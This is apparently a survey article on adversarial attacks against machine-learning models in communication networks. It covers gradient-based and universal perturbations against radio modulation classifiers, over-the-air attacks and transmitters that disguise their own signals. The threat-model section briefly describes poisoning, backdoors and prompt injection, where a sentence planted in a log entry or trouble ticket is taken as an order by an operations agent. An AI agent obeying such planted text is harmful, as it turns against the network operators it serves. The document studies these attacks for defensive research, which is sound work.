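# Adversarial Attacks and Defences for Machine Learning in Communication Networks

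## Learned models in networks and the ways to attack them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how someone can make a learned model give wrong answers, corrupt it while it learns, or copy it, and what the model's owner can do about it. The best-known result concerns the adversarial perturbation, a small change to a model's input that an attacker computes to cause a wrong output. In the standard example from image recognition, a faint pattern laid over a photograph of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data* (Adesina, Hsieh et al., 2020) gives a radio example, in which a small addition to a signal in QPSK, a common transmission format, makes a model that identifies formats label it 16-QAM.

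Communication networks have become a target because engineers now use learned models at almost every stage between the antenna and the control room. These models differ in their inputs, who can access those inputs, and the consequences of a mistake.

### The models along a message's path

When a phone uploads a photograph, its modem splits the file into groups of bits and sends each group as a symbol, a point on a plane with two coordinates called in-phase (I) and quadrature (Q). QPSK has four points, so each symbol carries two bits, while 16-QAM has sixteen points and carries four bits per symbol. The receiving radio digitises the incoming wave into a stream of I/Q samples, which are pairs of coordinates on the same plane.

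The points never arrive where the phone put them. Between the two antennas the signal weakens, its phase rotates and echoes from buildings pile up on it. Engineers call these effects together the channel. Where echoes are negligible, one complex number h describes it:

r = h·s + n

Here s is the symbol the phone sent, r is what the base station receives and n is noise. The size of h gives the attenuation and its angle gives the rotation. The signal-to-noise ratio is the power of h·s divided by the power of n. Radio engineers express such ratios in decibels (dB), ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so 10 dB means ten times the power, 20 dB a hundred times and −10 dB a tenth.

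A modulation classifier infers from received samples how a signal encodes its bits. A phone's base station does not need one, because the two agree on the format beforehand. The classifier is more useful to outsiders who police the spectrum or listen to other people's transmissions, so the first learned model to process the phone's signal may belong to one of them. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) mention both spectrum monitoring and electromagnetic reconnaissance in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Empowered Communication Systems and Networks*.

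The base station has to undo h before it can recover the bits, so the phone's signal includes pilots, which are symbols that both ends know in advance. Dividing a received pilot by the known one gives a rough estimate of h at that moment and frequency. A neural receiver replaces this calculation, or a longer stretch of the receiving chain, with a trained network. The version Deutsche Telekom (2026) tested estimates the channel. Wang and colleagues note that other designs go directly from received symbols to bits.

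Traffic in the other direction poses a harder problem, because the base station often cannot measure the channel towards the phone and depends on the phone to report it. The report is the channel state information (CSI), and with many antennas a full one would eat up the phone's own transmission capacity. A CSI compressor splits the job in two. An encoder in the phone shrinks the measurement to a short string of bits and a decoder in the base station reconstructs it. To score the result, engineers compare the antenna weights w that the true channel calls for with the weights ŵ that come out of the decoder. Huang, Wen and Li (2025), in *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN*, give the usual measure, the squared generalised cosine similarity:

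SGCS = |ŵᴴw|² / (‖ŵ‖²·‖w‖²)

The similarity score equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. 3GPP's *FL summary 1 on CSI compression via two-sided model* (2026) reproduces results from the vendor ZTE in which a 64-bit report scored 0.745 for the first data stream and a 384-bit report scored 0.917. Reports can also become outdated before the next one arrives, since Huang and colleagues put the usual interval between them at 40 to 160 milliseconds, long enough for a moving user's channel to change. A related model, the CSI predictor, therefore predicts the channel 4 or 8 milliseconds ahead.

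A base station with many antennas can concentrate its energy in a beam. Trying every beam takes airtime, so a beam selector measures a few and predicts which of the others would serve the phone best.

After the photograph leaves the radio, it travels as packets through the wired part of the network, where an intrusion detector labels traffic harmless or malicious from features such as packet sizes and the time between packets. Software also supervises the base stations. In O-RAN, an architecture with open interfaces between components from different suppliers, this software can include third-party control applications called xApps and rApps. An xApp acts within about 10 milliseconds to 1 second, for instance to move users between cells. An rApp acts over longer periods, for instance to set policy for a whole district.

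The path ends with the operator's staff and, increasingly, an operations agent, which is a large language model with access to network tools. *Foundation Models for Wireless Communications* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) describes agents that use technical standards, telemetry and external tools to troubleshoot and control networks. It also describes a change lower down, from one small model per task to a single large model pre-trained on wireless data and adapted to many tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey of Wireless Foundation Models for AI-Native 6G Networks* (Khan, Al Sbeihi et al., 2026) lists channel estimation, CSI feedback, localisation and signal classification among the tasks that could share one such model.

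### What is standard, what is on trial and what is in service

3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies behind the mobile-network specifications, has added learned models to the radio link one function at a time. Its *38.300v19.3.0*, the general description of the 5G radio network, names three features that AI may enhance: beam management, CSI prediction and positioning. CSI compression comes later, partly because an encoder from one manufacturer has to match a decoder from another. Jain and Chen (2026), in *3GPP Release 20*, place it in Release 20, whose detailed protocols 3GPP plans to freeze in March 2027. They also report that 6G must be able to run without AI, a design rule that matters for security. The 5G framework already has a similar fallback. According to Huang and colleagues, a phone sets a one-bit warning flag when its CSI predictions score below a threshold several times in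 a row, and the network can then update the model, restore an earlier version or go back to conventional reporting. The framework is meant to catch models that have drifted out of date. An attack that kept the scores just above the threshold would presumably not trigger the flag.

A feature in a specification may not be deployed anywhere. Among radio models with published results, a neural-network scheduler that predicts radio conditions and matches transmissions to them is probably the furthest along in deployment. Ericsson (2026) announced in May that T-Mobile had moved it into large-scale trials on live traffic, with close to 10% more data per unit of spectrum and up to 15% more downlink throughput than rule-based software. TechRadar's *This is a wow moment* reports that T-Mobile and Ericsson also tested AI-managed beamforming in New York, with 16% more throughput per user at peak hours.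 T-Mobile did not specify the number of sites.

Learned channel estimation is further from deployment. Deutsche Telekom measured 10 to 15% more uplink throughput in laboratories in Bonn and Oulu but has yet to run its field trial. In October 2026, T-Mobile, Nokia and Nvidia completed a call through a commercial site on "AI-RAN" equipment, meaning radio-network software on processors that can also run AI models. As TechRadar points out, the companies gave no performance data for the AI, so the call mainly proved that Nokia's software runs on Nvidia's chips in a live network. Nokia (2026) scheduled pilots for the end of the year and commercial availability for 2027. About 20 carriers were working with the two companies by November, but Observer's *Nokia CEO Justin Hotard Takes His Nvidia-Backed Network Pitch to VodafoneThree* (2026) noted that Nokia still had to turn the interest into an order.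 The efficiency figures also need some caution, since Nokia's reportedly come from internal tests under controlled conditions and from projections (TelecomTV, *Nokia bangs louder on the AI-RAN drum*).

There is less evidence on the other models. Aira Technologies (2026) describes an rApp written by a generative model and run on Ericsson's platform in a test environment representative of AT&T's network. In an October release, Nokia (2026) announced AI agents for network operations, but a product launch does not show how much authority operators will give them. Wang and colleagues describe intrusion detection systems as extensively used, but these include systems that match traffic against fixed signatures, so it is unclear how many operators depend on a learned detector. The main users of modulation classifiers, in defence and spectrum enforcement, tend to publish little about what they run.

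The attacks that Wang and colleagues cite are researchers' experiments. They show that models of these kinds can fail under attack, but not how often, if ever, a criminal or hostile state has attacked one in a working network. That is also hard to establish from outside, because an operator whose channel estimator misbehaves for an hour sees lost throughput, which has many innocent causes. Sagduyu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *When Wireless Security Meets Machine Learning*, called for a public wireless security database modelled on the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of software flaws. Three years later, Wang and colleagues complained that researchers had few 5G devices with machine learning on which to test the risks.

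### Adversarial examples as an optimisation problem

Let f be a classifier, x its input (say 128 I/Q samples, which makes 256 numbers), y the correct label and δ the perturbation. An adversarial example is an input x + δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the perturbation and ε is the attacker's budget. Two measures dominate. ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single number. ‖δ‖₂ is the ordinary length of the vector, and its square is the energy of the perturbation, which makes it the natural choice for radio. An attacker can fix the budget and do as much harm as possible within it:

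maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Or the attacker can look for the cheapest perturbation that works:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ over δ, subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y

Both versions describe an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack replaces the condition with f(x + δ) = t, where t is a label the attacker chooses. Channel estimators and CSI decoders output numbers instead of labels, so they have no decision boundary, and the attacker maximises the error in the output.

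A linear toy model shows why small perturbations can have large effects. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of its 256 inputs by a weight of size m, some positive and some negative, adds up the products and picks a label by the sign of the sum. An attacker who shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by 256·ε·m. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and typically move it by √256·ε·m, or 16·ε·m. The attacker therefore moves the sum 16 times as far as random noise of equal power typically does, and the noise would need 256 times the power, about 24 dB more, to typically match the attack. Deep networks are not linear, and this is probably not the whole explanation, but many of them behave linearly enough for small input changes that the toy model is a fair guide.

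### The standard attack algorithms

The *fast gradient method* applies the toy argument to a real network. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, g = ∇ₓL(f(x), y), which gives for every input number the direction in which the loss rises. One step along it uses up the whole budget:

δ = ε·sign(g) for a limit on ‖δ‖∞

δ = ε·g / ‖g‖₂ for a limit on ‖δ‖₂

For a targeted attack, the loss is computed for the target label t, and the step is taken in the opposite direction to reduce that loss. The method requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, but it is crude because the gradient at x may not predict the loss at x + δ well.

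*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) repairs this with many small steps. It starts from a random perturbation within the budget, and at each round recomputes the gradient at the current point, takes a step of size α and pulls the result back inside the limit:

δₖ₊₁ = Π( δₖ + α·sign(∇ₓL(f(x + δₖ), y)) )

Under the common limit ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, the projection Π clips each coordinate of δ to the range from −ε to ε. Under the other common limit, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, it multiplies any perturbation whose norm exceeds ε by ε/‖δ‖₂ and leaves others unchanged; the step then usually follows the normalised gradient instead of its sign. Attackers commonly run PGD from several random starts and keep the best result.

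The *Carlini–Wagner attack*, after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, goes after the smallest perturbation that works. The condition "the model must output t" is awkward for an optimiser, so the attack swaps it for a penalty. Let Zₜ be the network's raw score for the target label and M the highest raw score among all other labels, both computed at x + δ. The attacker then solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·max(M − Zₜ, −κ) over δ

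The penalty falls as the target label's score approaches the highest score among the other labels, and stops falling once it exceeds that score by a margin κ. Attackers set κ higher when the perturbation needs to survive some disturbance. A binary search finds the smallest constant c for which the attack succeeds. This search makes the attack slow, but the attack often finds smaller perturbations than methods that use a fixed budget.

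All three need the particular input x before they can start, which is inconvenient when x is a radio signal that will be over in a millisecond. A *universal perturbation* avoids the wait. It is a single δ, computed in advance, that satisfies

Probability[ f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) ] ≥ 1 − ξ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

for inputs x drawn at random from the kind of data that the model normally processes, where ξ is the share of failures that the attacker will tolerate. The original procedure runs as follows:

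1. Collect a set of typical inputs and set δ to zero.
2. Take the inputs in turn. If the current δ already fools the model on an input, move on.
3. If it does not, find the smallest extra perturbation that pushes this input across a decision boundary, add it to δ and project the sum back inside the budget.
4. Go through the set again until δ fools the model on the desired share of inputs.

A newer variant skips the boundary search and runs PGD on the average loss over the whole set.

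### Threat models

These algorithms all assume an attacker who can compute the model's gradients and add δ to its input. Whether anyone can do this in a given network depends on the threat model, which describes the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. A complete threat model might specify that the attacker wants a monitoring station to label QPSK as 16-QAM, has a copy of the classifier, transmits from a separate antenna, and delivers a perturbation 10 dB weaker than the legitimate signal, with both measured at the station. The same algorithm may fail if any of these conditions changes.

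An attacker in a network may want more than a wrong label, such as slower service for everybody, a larger share of capacity, or passage for malicious traffic. Adversarial attacks can also protect legitimate users. Adesina and colleagues describe transmitters that perturb their own signals so that an eavesdropper's classifier fails while the intended receiver still decodes the message.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, while a black-box attacker sees at most its inputs and outputs. Attackers who lack full knowledge usually prepare perturbations on a surrogate model, an imitation of the target, in the hope that they will also work on the target itself. Adesina and colleagues warn that this is harder over radio than online, because there is usually no public interface to query and the attacker collects training data through a different channel from the victim's. Standards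 may make it easier. One option that 3GPP is considering for CSI compression is a fully specified reference model, and a published encoder would give attackers a good surrogate without their having to build one. Widely shared wireless foundation models could have the same effect.

Budgets take several forms: queries, altered packets, a fraction of the training data. For radio signals the standard one is the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), the power of the perturbation over that of the legitimate signal. Measured at the receiver, where x and δ are what the model takes in, it is

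PSR = 10·log₁₀( ‖δ‖₂² / ‖x‖₂² ) dB

Where the PSR is measured matters, because the perturbation and the signal usually travel different distances. Wang and colleagues cite an attack on Wi-Fi fingerprinting that succeeded more than 90% of the time at a PSR of about −18 dB, which means the perturbation had about 1.6% of the signal's power. They do not say where along the link that figure applies.

Access is the part of the threat model that best separates one family of attacks from another.

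- **Inputs.** An evasion attack alters the inputs of a trained model and leaves the model unchanged. Every algorithm above belongs here.
- **Training.** A poisoning attack corrupts the data or updates from which a model learns. It may lower accuracy across the board, or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a chosen trigger. Backdoors need access twice, once during training and again to present the trigger.
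- **Outputs.** Here the attacker changes nothing and learns from the model's answers. Wang and colleagues list model stealing, which builds a copy; model inversion, which reconstructs training data; and membership inference, which establishes whether a given record was in the training set.
- **Instructions in text.** Language models take commands and data through the same channel. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts a sentence in a log entry or a trouble ticket and an operations agent treats it as an order. No gradient is necessary, and neither is a small budget in any mathematical sense.

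Attackers can also use machine learning themselves. Sagduyu and colleagues describe a generative network that learned to imitate legitimate radio signals well enough for spoofing, and jammers that used deep learning. The system under attack need not contain a learned model, and the defences are those of ordinary radio security. In one case they report, both the attacker and the target used machine learning. The jammer first used deep learning to infer how a spectrum-sensing classifier behaves, then attacked that classifier by evasion and poisoning.

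### How earlier surveys divided the field

Adesina and colleagues organised their review by wireless task and spent much of the introduction on what sets radio apart, above all the channel between the attacker and the model. Wang and colleagues covered a wider range of applications, including signal processing, resource allocation, network management and intrusion detection, and sorted defences into those that detect attacks and those that make the model more robust. They focused on classifiers and gave less space to estimators and controllers.

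Much of this literature draws on image classification. Wang and colleagues begin their survey with pictures of three attacks, which target a photograph, a traffic sign (with a laser beam) and CSI, and only the last concerns a network. The algorithms carry over to networks fairly easily. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which PGD and several related methods fooled networks trained on internet-traffic datasets in 63 to 100% of attempts. However, the limit on perturbation size, ε, needs a different justification. In an image, ε stands for what a person would fail to notice. Nobody looks at I/Q samples, so the limit on a radio perturbation has to come from the attacker's transmitter, the need to leave a message decodable, or the chance that a monitoring station detects the extra signal. A paper that takes its ε from image research has not yet shown that its attack is either feasible or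 hard to detect on a real link.

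## Adversarial signals sent over the air

Most early radio attacks targeted modulation classifiers, partly because public datasets of labelled signals exist for them. These classifiers are also convenient for studying how the radio channel affects an attack. In such an attack, a transmitter sends a signal to its intended receiver, a monitoring station listens in and classifies the signal's modulation, and an attacker sends a second signal that adds to the first at the station's antenna.

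Suppose the classifier takes 128 I/Q samples at a time. The station receives

r = Hx + Gd + n

where x is what the transmitter sends, d is what the attacker sends and n is noise, each written as a column of 128 complex numbers. H is the transmitter's channel to the station and G is the attacker's. Both are diagonal matrices, so sample k is simply rₖ = hₖxₖ + gₖdₖ + nₖ. (Strong echoes would mix neighbouring samples, which this form leaves out.) An over-the-air perturbation is a signal d such that

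f(Hx + Gd + n) ≠ y, subject to ‖d‖₂² ≤ P

The budget P limits what the attacker transmits, but only Gd reaches the classifier. The attacker controls d and, at best, knows G.

A noise jammer also transmits a signal d, but d is random and is usually meant to stop a receiver from decoding anything. The jammer needs the right frequency and enough power, but no knowledge of any model. An attacker sending an over-the-air perturbation computes its shape from the classifier, and the perturbation can leave the message fully decodable.

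A transmitter can also disguise its own signal by adding the perturbation before sending, so the station receives r = H(x + d) + n. This makes the attack easier because the signal and perturbation arrive together through the same channel. However, the intended receiver also gets the altered signal, which can disrupt the transmitter's own communication. *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2019) calls this attack "self protect" and calls a perturbation from a separate device "cover". It uses "direct access" only for experiments that add the perturbation straight to the classifier's input, as if the attacker had broken into the station's signal processing.

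A separate device can also send perturbations to help the transmitter. *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (Sandler, Relich and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical drone swarm in which one well-equipped drone broadcasts perturbations that hide the signal formats of all the others.

### What alignment is worth

In the linear example of the previous section, a perturbation aligned with the classifier's 256 weights moved the score 16 times as far as typical random noise of equal energy, an advantage of about 24 dB.

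The channel can destroy that alignment. Write each sample's two weights, one for I and one for Q, as a single complex number wₖ. The score is then the real part of Σ wₖ*·rₖ, where the star flips the sign of the Q part. An aligned perturbation is c·wₖ for some constant c, and it shifts the score by c·Σ|wₖ|². If the channel rotates every sample by an angle a, the shift becomes

Re( Σ wₖ*·c·wₖ·e^(ja) ) = c·Σ|wₖ|²·cos a

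A phase rotation of 60 degrees halves the perturbation's effect, and one of 90 degrees removes it. At 180 degrees, the perturbation pushes the classifier towards the right answer. At 5 GHz the wavelength is 6 cm, so a movement that lengthens the path by just 1.5 cm rotates the phase by 90 degrees.

If the rotation varies randomly from sample to sample, the contributions mostly cancel and the typical shift falls to that of random noise with equal energy, so the attacker loses the full 24 dB.

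### The case for a practical attack

The argument that such attacks threaten real monitoring stations rests on five premises:

1. The attacker knows the classifier, or can build a good enough surrogate.
2. The attacker knows the signal that reaches the classifier.
3. The attacker knows its own channel to the station.
4. The perturbation arrives in step with the signal, in both time and frequency.
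5. With this knowledge, the attacker needs much less power than a noise jammer.

If all five hold, a weak, unnoticed transmitter can mislead the station. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) made the first case of this kind in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*. They tested the claim about power and relaxed some assumptions about knowledge and timing, but left out the channel.

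The attack targeted VT-CNN2, a small convolutional network, and was tested on RML2016.10a, a public synthetic dataset that much of the later work also uses. The dataset holds 220,000 signals of 128 I/Q samples each, in 11 modulation formats and at 20 signal-to-noise ratios from −20 to 18 dB. For each of the ten wrong labels, the attack takes a fast-gradient step towards that label and uses bisection to find the smallest step that works. It then keeps the smallest of the ten steps.

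Sadeghi and Larsson compared the perturbation's power with that of the noise as well as that of the signal. In decibels, the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) is the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) plus the signal-to-noise ratio, so if the signal is 10 dB above the noise, a perturbation with a PSR of −10 dB is as strong as the noise. They proposed calling a perturbation imperceptible if it is no stronger than the noise. With a perturbation about as strong as the noise, their attack caused 100% misclassification at all three signal-to-noise ratios they tried.

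This is a severe result for the classifier, but it comes from a direct-access experiment, which set G to the identity matrix and gave the attacker r itself.

### Knowing the classifier

Sadeghi and Larsson also attacked VT-CNN2 without access to it. They computed a universal perturbation on a surrogate with a quite different design, a fully connected network, and found it about as damaging to VT-CNN2 as one computed on VT-CNN2 itself. Flowers and colleagues point out that this attack assumed knowledge of the entire training dataset, which is more than the term "black-box" suggests.

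*Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) tested surrogate-based attacks under less favourable conditions, with a fading channel and a surrogate trained on different data. When the surrogate had the same architecture as the target, the attack was still useful, and about as effective as one by an attacker who knows the model but has only statistical knowledge of the channel. Adding one hidden layer of 256 units to the surrogate made the attack roughly as weak, at high perturbation power, as one that ignores the channel.

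The two results conflict, and the less favourable one is probably closer to what an outsider would face, because the operator of a monitoring station has no reason to publish its architecture or training data.

### Knowing the signal, and arriving on time

An input-specific attack has to compute its perturbation from the received signal r before r reaches the station. At 10 million samples per second, 128 samples last 12.8 microseconds. In that time, a separate attacker would have to receive the signal, run the classifier forwards and backwards, and get the perturbation to the station. Radio waves travel less than 4 km in that time, which limits the attacker's range even if the computation is instantaneous. The attacker also can't know all of r in advance, because the station's own receiver adds noise. Hameed, György and Gündüz (2019), in *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense*, therefore treat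 Sadeghi and Larsson's input-specific attack as an "oracle", useful only as a baseline.

Universal perturbations avoid the problem, and Sadeghi and Larsson found a fast way to make one. They computed the loss gradient for 50 sample signals, scaled the gradients to the same length, stacked them in a matrix and took its first principal component, the direction that the gradients have most in common. This took 0.3 seconds, compared with 20 to 30 seconds for the standard procedure, and the resulting perturbation fooled the classifier more often. At a PSR of −10 dB, measured at the classifier's input, it halved the classifier's accuracy.

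Timing errors make input-specific perturbations much less effective. Flowers and colleagues computed perturbations with the fast gradient sign method, then shifted the classifier's window by four samples, which was half a symbol in their set-up. Accuracy recovered by 20% for a perturbation 12 dB below the signal, while the shift had little effect on unperturbed signals. At 10 million samples per second, four samples correspond to a path difference of 120 metres, an error that a separate attacker could easily make.

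Universal perturbations are much less sensitive to time shifts. Sadeghi and Larsson shifted theirs by a random number of samples, wrapping the end around to the beginning, and found it nearly as destructive as before. This suggests that an attacker could simply repeat the 128-sample pattern without a break, since every window of 128 samples would then contain the whole pattern, only with a different starting point.

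Frequency is harder to get right. No two oscillators run at exactly the same rate, and a mismatch makes the phase turn steadily during the transmission. Flowers and colleagues found that an offset of 0.1% of the sample rate, which turns the phase by 46 degrees over 128 samples, made the classifier about 10% more accurate on perturbed signals. They had trained this classifier to tolerate offsets of up to 1% in ordinary signals, but had computed the perturbations without any offset.

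To handle unknown phase, Sandler and colleagues randomly rotated the sample signals while computing the universal perturbation. They describe this change as crucial for transmission over a real link. It could not work in the linear example, because a half turn always reverses the shift. But a deep classifier with many labels has decision boundaries on all sides, so a perturbation and its negative may both cross one.

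Universal perturbations are more convenient for the attacker but weaker than input-specific ones. In simulation, Sandler and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise after the perturbation. The universal perturbations eventually stopped working completely, while input-specific ones from PGD still worked when the noise was as strong as the perturbation. Universal perturbations were also poor at making the classifier output a chosen label, and pushed most signals towards the same few formats. An attacker with one precomputed signal can probably confuse a station, but would struggle to make it report a particular format.

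### Knowing the channel

Until 2020, simulated attacks mostly added the perturbation at the receiver or passed it through noise alone. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) modelled a separate channel from the attacker to the receiver. It kept the VT-CNN2 classifier, the RML2016.10a dataset and a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, but passed the perturbation through path loss typical of a city, random shadowing and Rayleigh fading, a standard model for signals that arrive by many paths. Sadeghi and Larsson's attack then failed, and at low perturbation power the classifier did almost as well as with no attack.

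Kim and colleagues tried several ways to compensate for the channel. The obvious one is to invert it, dividing each sample of the desired perturbation by gₖ so that the channel restores the original shape. A better one, which they call the maximum received perturbation power attack, multiplies by the conjugate instead:

dₖ ∝ gₖ*·δₖ, so that the station receives gₖdₖ ∝ |gₖ|²·δₖ

Inversion and the conjugate both cancel the rotation, but they allocate power differently. Take two samples with equal weights, one with a channel gain of 1 and the other with 0.1. Inversion puts 99% of the attacker's power into the weak sample to bring the two to the same level, while the conjugate puts 99% into the strong one. In the linear example, the conjugate moves the score five times as far with the same total power (a 14 dB advantage). The conjugate attack also clearly outperformed inversion in the simulations.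 An untargeted version did better still at most power levels, because it could move in any harmful direction and not just towards one of ten labels.

This restores the attack only for someone who knows G. An attacker who knows only the distribution of channels can draw many random channels from it, compute a perturbation for each and use the first principal component of those perturbations. Kim and colleagues compared this attacker with one who knew the channel exactly but not the signal, and who built a universal perturbation from 40 signals collected earlier. The second attacker did better, so for this classifier at least, knowing the channel was more useful than knowing the signal.

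The channel may also be harder for the attacker to learn. Radios normally estimate a channel from pilots or CSI reports sent by the other end, and a passive monitoring station sends neither. The attacker may know the station's rough location and the terrain, which gives a plausible distribution for G but hardly the phase of each path. The attacker can learn more about the channel to a receiver that also transmits, such as a base station.

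The attack also depends on where the receiver is. In their longer paper, Kim and colleagues computed a perturbation for one receiver's channel and found that it had no effect on a second receiver. To fool both with one broadcast, they combined the two gradients before fixing the direction of the signal:

d ∝ −( v₁·G₁*∇L₁ + v₂·G₂*∇L₂ )

Here ∇L₁ and ∇L₂ are the gradients of the loss for the label the attacker wants, G₁ and G₂ are the channels to the two receivers, and v₁ and v₂ are the weights given to each receiver. This joint design worked better than adding two separately computed perturbations. Equal weights worked best when the two channels had the same statistics. When one channel had twice the fading variance of the other, giving two thirds of the weight to the receiver with the lower variance worked better. These results assume that the attacker knows both channels exactly, so attacking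 more receivers requires more information. The same paper also proposes randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to the classifier's inputs.

An attacker can do better with several antennas, but spreading the same power over several attackers does not seem to help. *Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Antennas Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) found no improvement from dividing a fixed power budget among single-antenna attackers in different places. One attacker with several antennas did much better if it sent each symbol from whichever antenna had the strongest channel at that instant, and its advantage grew with the number of antennas. Sharing power among all the antennas did worse. This is slightly surprising, because in the linear example sending from every antenna with matched phases is at least as good as choosing the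 best one. The ranking may therefore depend on how the paper divided the power. With either method, the attacker has to know a separate channel for each antenna.

### Power compared with a jammer

The measured advantage over noise is smaller than the linear example suggests. In Flowers and colleagues' direct-access test on RML2016.10a, a perturbation 10 dB below the signal pushed VT-CNN2's accuracy below random guessing. Gaussian noise needed 8 dB more power to do the same damage, compared with 24 dB in the linear example. The difference is probably because the one-step method they used does not find the best perturbation, and because noise also makes different formats look alike, which a linear score does not capture.

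An 8 dB advantage is still a factor of six in power, but it leaves little room for error. If the cosine rule also held for the real network, a phase error of about 67 degrees would cancel it.

The advantage also depends on the length of the classifier's input. Flowers and colleagues trained three versions of one network on inputs of 128, 256 and 512 samples. Longer inputs gave higher accuracy without an attack, but the order reversed once the perturbation came within 15 dB of the signal. The linear example predicts something similar, since the advantage over noise grows with the square root of the number of inputs and reaches about 30 dB at 512 samples. Lengthening the input to cope with noise may therefore make the classifier easier to attack.

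Some signals are easier to disguise than others. In two examples that Flowers and colleagues examined, the classifier's label for a 16-QAM signal changed when the perturbation was nearly 30 dB weaker than the signal, while the label for a BPSK signal, which has only two constellation points, did not change until the perturbation was about 15 dB weaker. More power did not always help the attack, and with very strong perturbations the classifier's output for the 16-QAM signal moved back towards the QAM family.

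How strong a transmitter the attacker needs is largely a matter of distance:

PSR at the station = PSR at the transmitters + 10·log₁₀( ‖G‖² / ‖H‖² )

where the last term compares the average power gains of the two channels. In open space, an attacker 100 metres from the station has a 20 dB better channel than a transmitter 1 km away. To arrive 10 dB below the signal of a 1-watt transmitter, it needs to send only 1 milliwatt. A jammer in the same spot would benefit just as much. The published curves from the fading simulations do not settle the question, because Kim and colleagues limit the attacker's transmitted power but plot accuracy against a PNR without stating where they measure it.

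An attacker choosing between a perturbation and noise jamming probably considers more than decibels. Jamming requires none of the knowledge in the first four premises, so an attacker who can spare the extra power and does not mind being noticed may prefer it. A perturbation is more attractive when secrecy matters or when friendly radios have to keep working on the same frequency. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems* (2021) makes the attack harder to notice by shaping universal perturbations to resemble ordinary Gaussian noise.

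### Transmitters that disguise their own signals

Most of these obstacles are smaller for a transmitter that perturbs its own signal. The transmitter already has the signal x, does not need to synchronise with another device, and sends the signal and perturbation through the same channel. The eavesdropper's noise is still unknown, and usually so is its classifier. The main difficulty is keeping down the bit error rate, the fraction of bits that the intended receiver decodes wrongly.

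Flowers and colleagues measured this trade-off in simulation, assuming that the transmitter knew the classifier fully and used no error-correcting code. For BPSK with a perturbation 8 dB below the signal, the transmitter needed only about 2 dB of extra power to match the error rate of an unperturbed link at 10 dB. An eavesdropper with a clear signal then misidentified the modulation format nearly every time, but one receiving at 10 dB still identified it correctly 20% of the time. Bringing that figure close to zero required a perturbation only 4 dB below the signal, which increased the extra power needed to about 4 dB. QPSK also needed 4 dB of extra power, with the eavesdropper's accuracy below 20%.

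The perturbations worked poorly with denser formats. With 8PSK, which has eight points on a circle, perturbations 8 dB below the signal or stronger caused bit errors even without noise. With 16-QAM, about 16% of bits were wrong when the perturbation was 4 dB below the signal, and about 25% when the two were equally strong. At those levels the perturbation often hurt the intended receiver more than the eavesdropper, and ordinary noise causing the same bit error rate would have made the signal harder to classify. Much of the difference between formats comes from the spacing of their points. If every format has an average power of 1, neighbouring points are 2 apart in BPSK and only 0.63 apart in 16-QAM, so the same perturbation is far more likely to make the receiver mistake a 16-QAM symbol for its neighbour. BPSK also carries no information in Q, so the transmitter can perturb that component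 with almost no effect on the bits received.

Later designs take the receiver's bit errors into account when computing the perturbation. Hameed and colleagues scale the perturbed signal back to the original power limit, so that any benefit does not come from extra transmit power, and optimise the perturbation to increase the eavesdropper's mistakes while keeping the receiver's error rate low. They also find that the transmitter can send fewer data bits per symbol and use the rest for error correction, which lowers the receiver's error rate without helping the eavesdropper. However, an eavesdropper's classifier resisted the perturbation much better when they trained it on signals at many noise levels, introduced in a planned order.

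DelVecchio, Flowers and Headley (2020), in *Effects of Forward Error Correction on Communications Aware Evasion Attacks*, replaced the gradient calculation with a second neural network that turns each outgoing signal into a disguised one in a single pass. They trained it on a weighted sum of three losses:

L = α·L_adv + β·L_comm + γ·L_pwr

L_adv is −log(1 − p), where p is the eavesdropper's confidence in the true format. L_comm multiplies the receiver's bit error rate by the distance the symbols have moved, because the error rate alone has no usable gradient. L_pwr is the perturbation's energy divided by the signal's. A larger α improves the disguise but worsens the link. Error-correcting codes improved this trade-off even though DelVecchio and colleagues did not give the network any information about which code the transmitter was using. Since most working radio systems already use such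 codes, the uncoded figures from 2019 probably overstate how much a disguise degrades the link.

### Hardware tests and recent work

Sandler and colleagues moved the attack from simulation to hardware using two software-defined radios, which let a computer set the transmitted samples directly. They trained a larger network on a newer RadioML dataset with 24 formats and 1,024 samples per signal. The network reached 82.5% accuracy when noise was low. They then transmitted clean and perturbed signals at 5 GHz over 4 to 16 feet (1.2 to 4.9 metres), and ran one more test at 16 feet without a line of sight.

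At 4 feet, accuracy on clean signals was 5.4% lower than in simulation, and accuracy on perturbed signals was 3.7% lower. If the channel had cancelled the perturbation's effect, accuracy on perturbed signals should have risen. Sandler and colleagues report that the intended receiver could still decode perturbed signals with few errors, and that the attack also worked when a separate device sent the perturbation. These results are strong evidence that perturbations can work over the air, which fading simulations had put in doubt.

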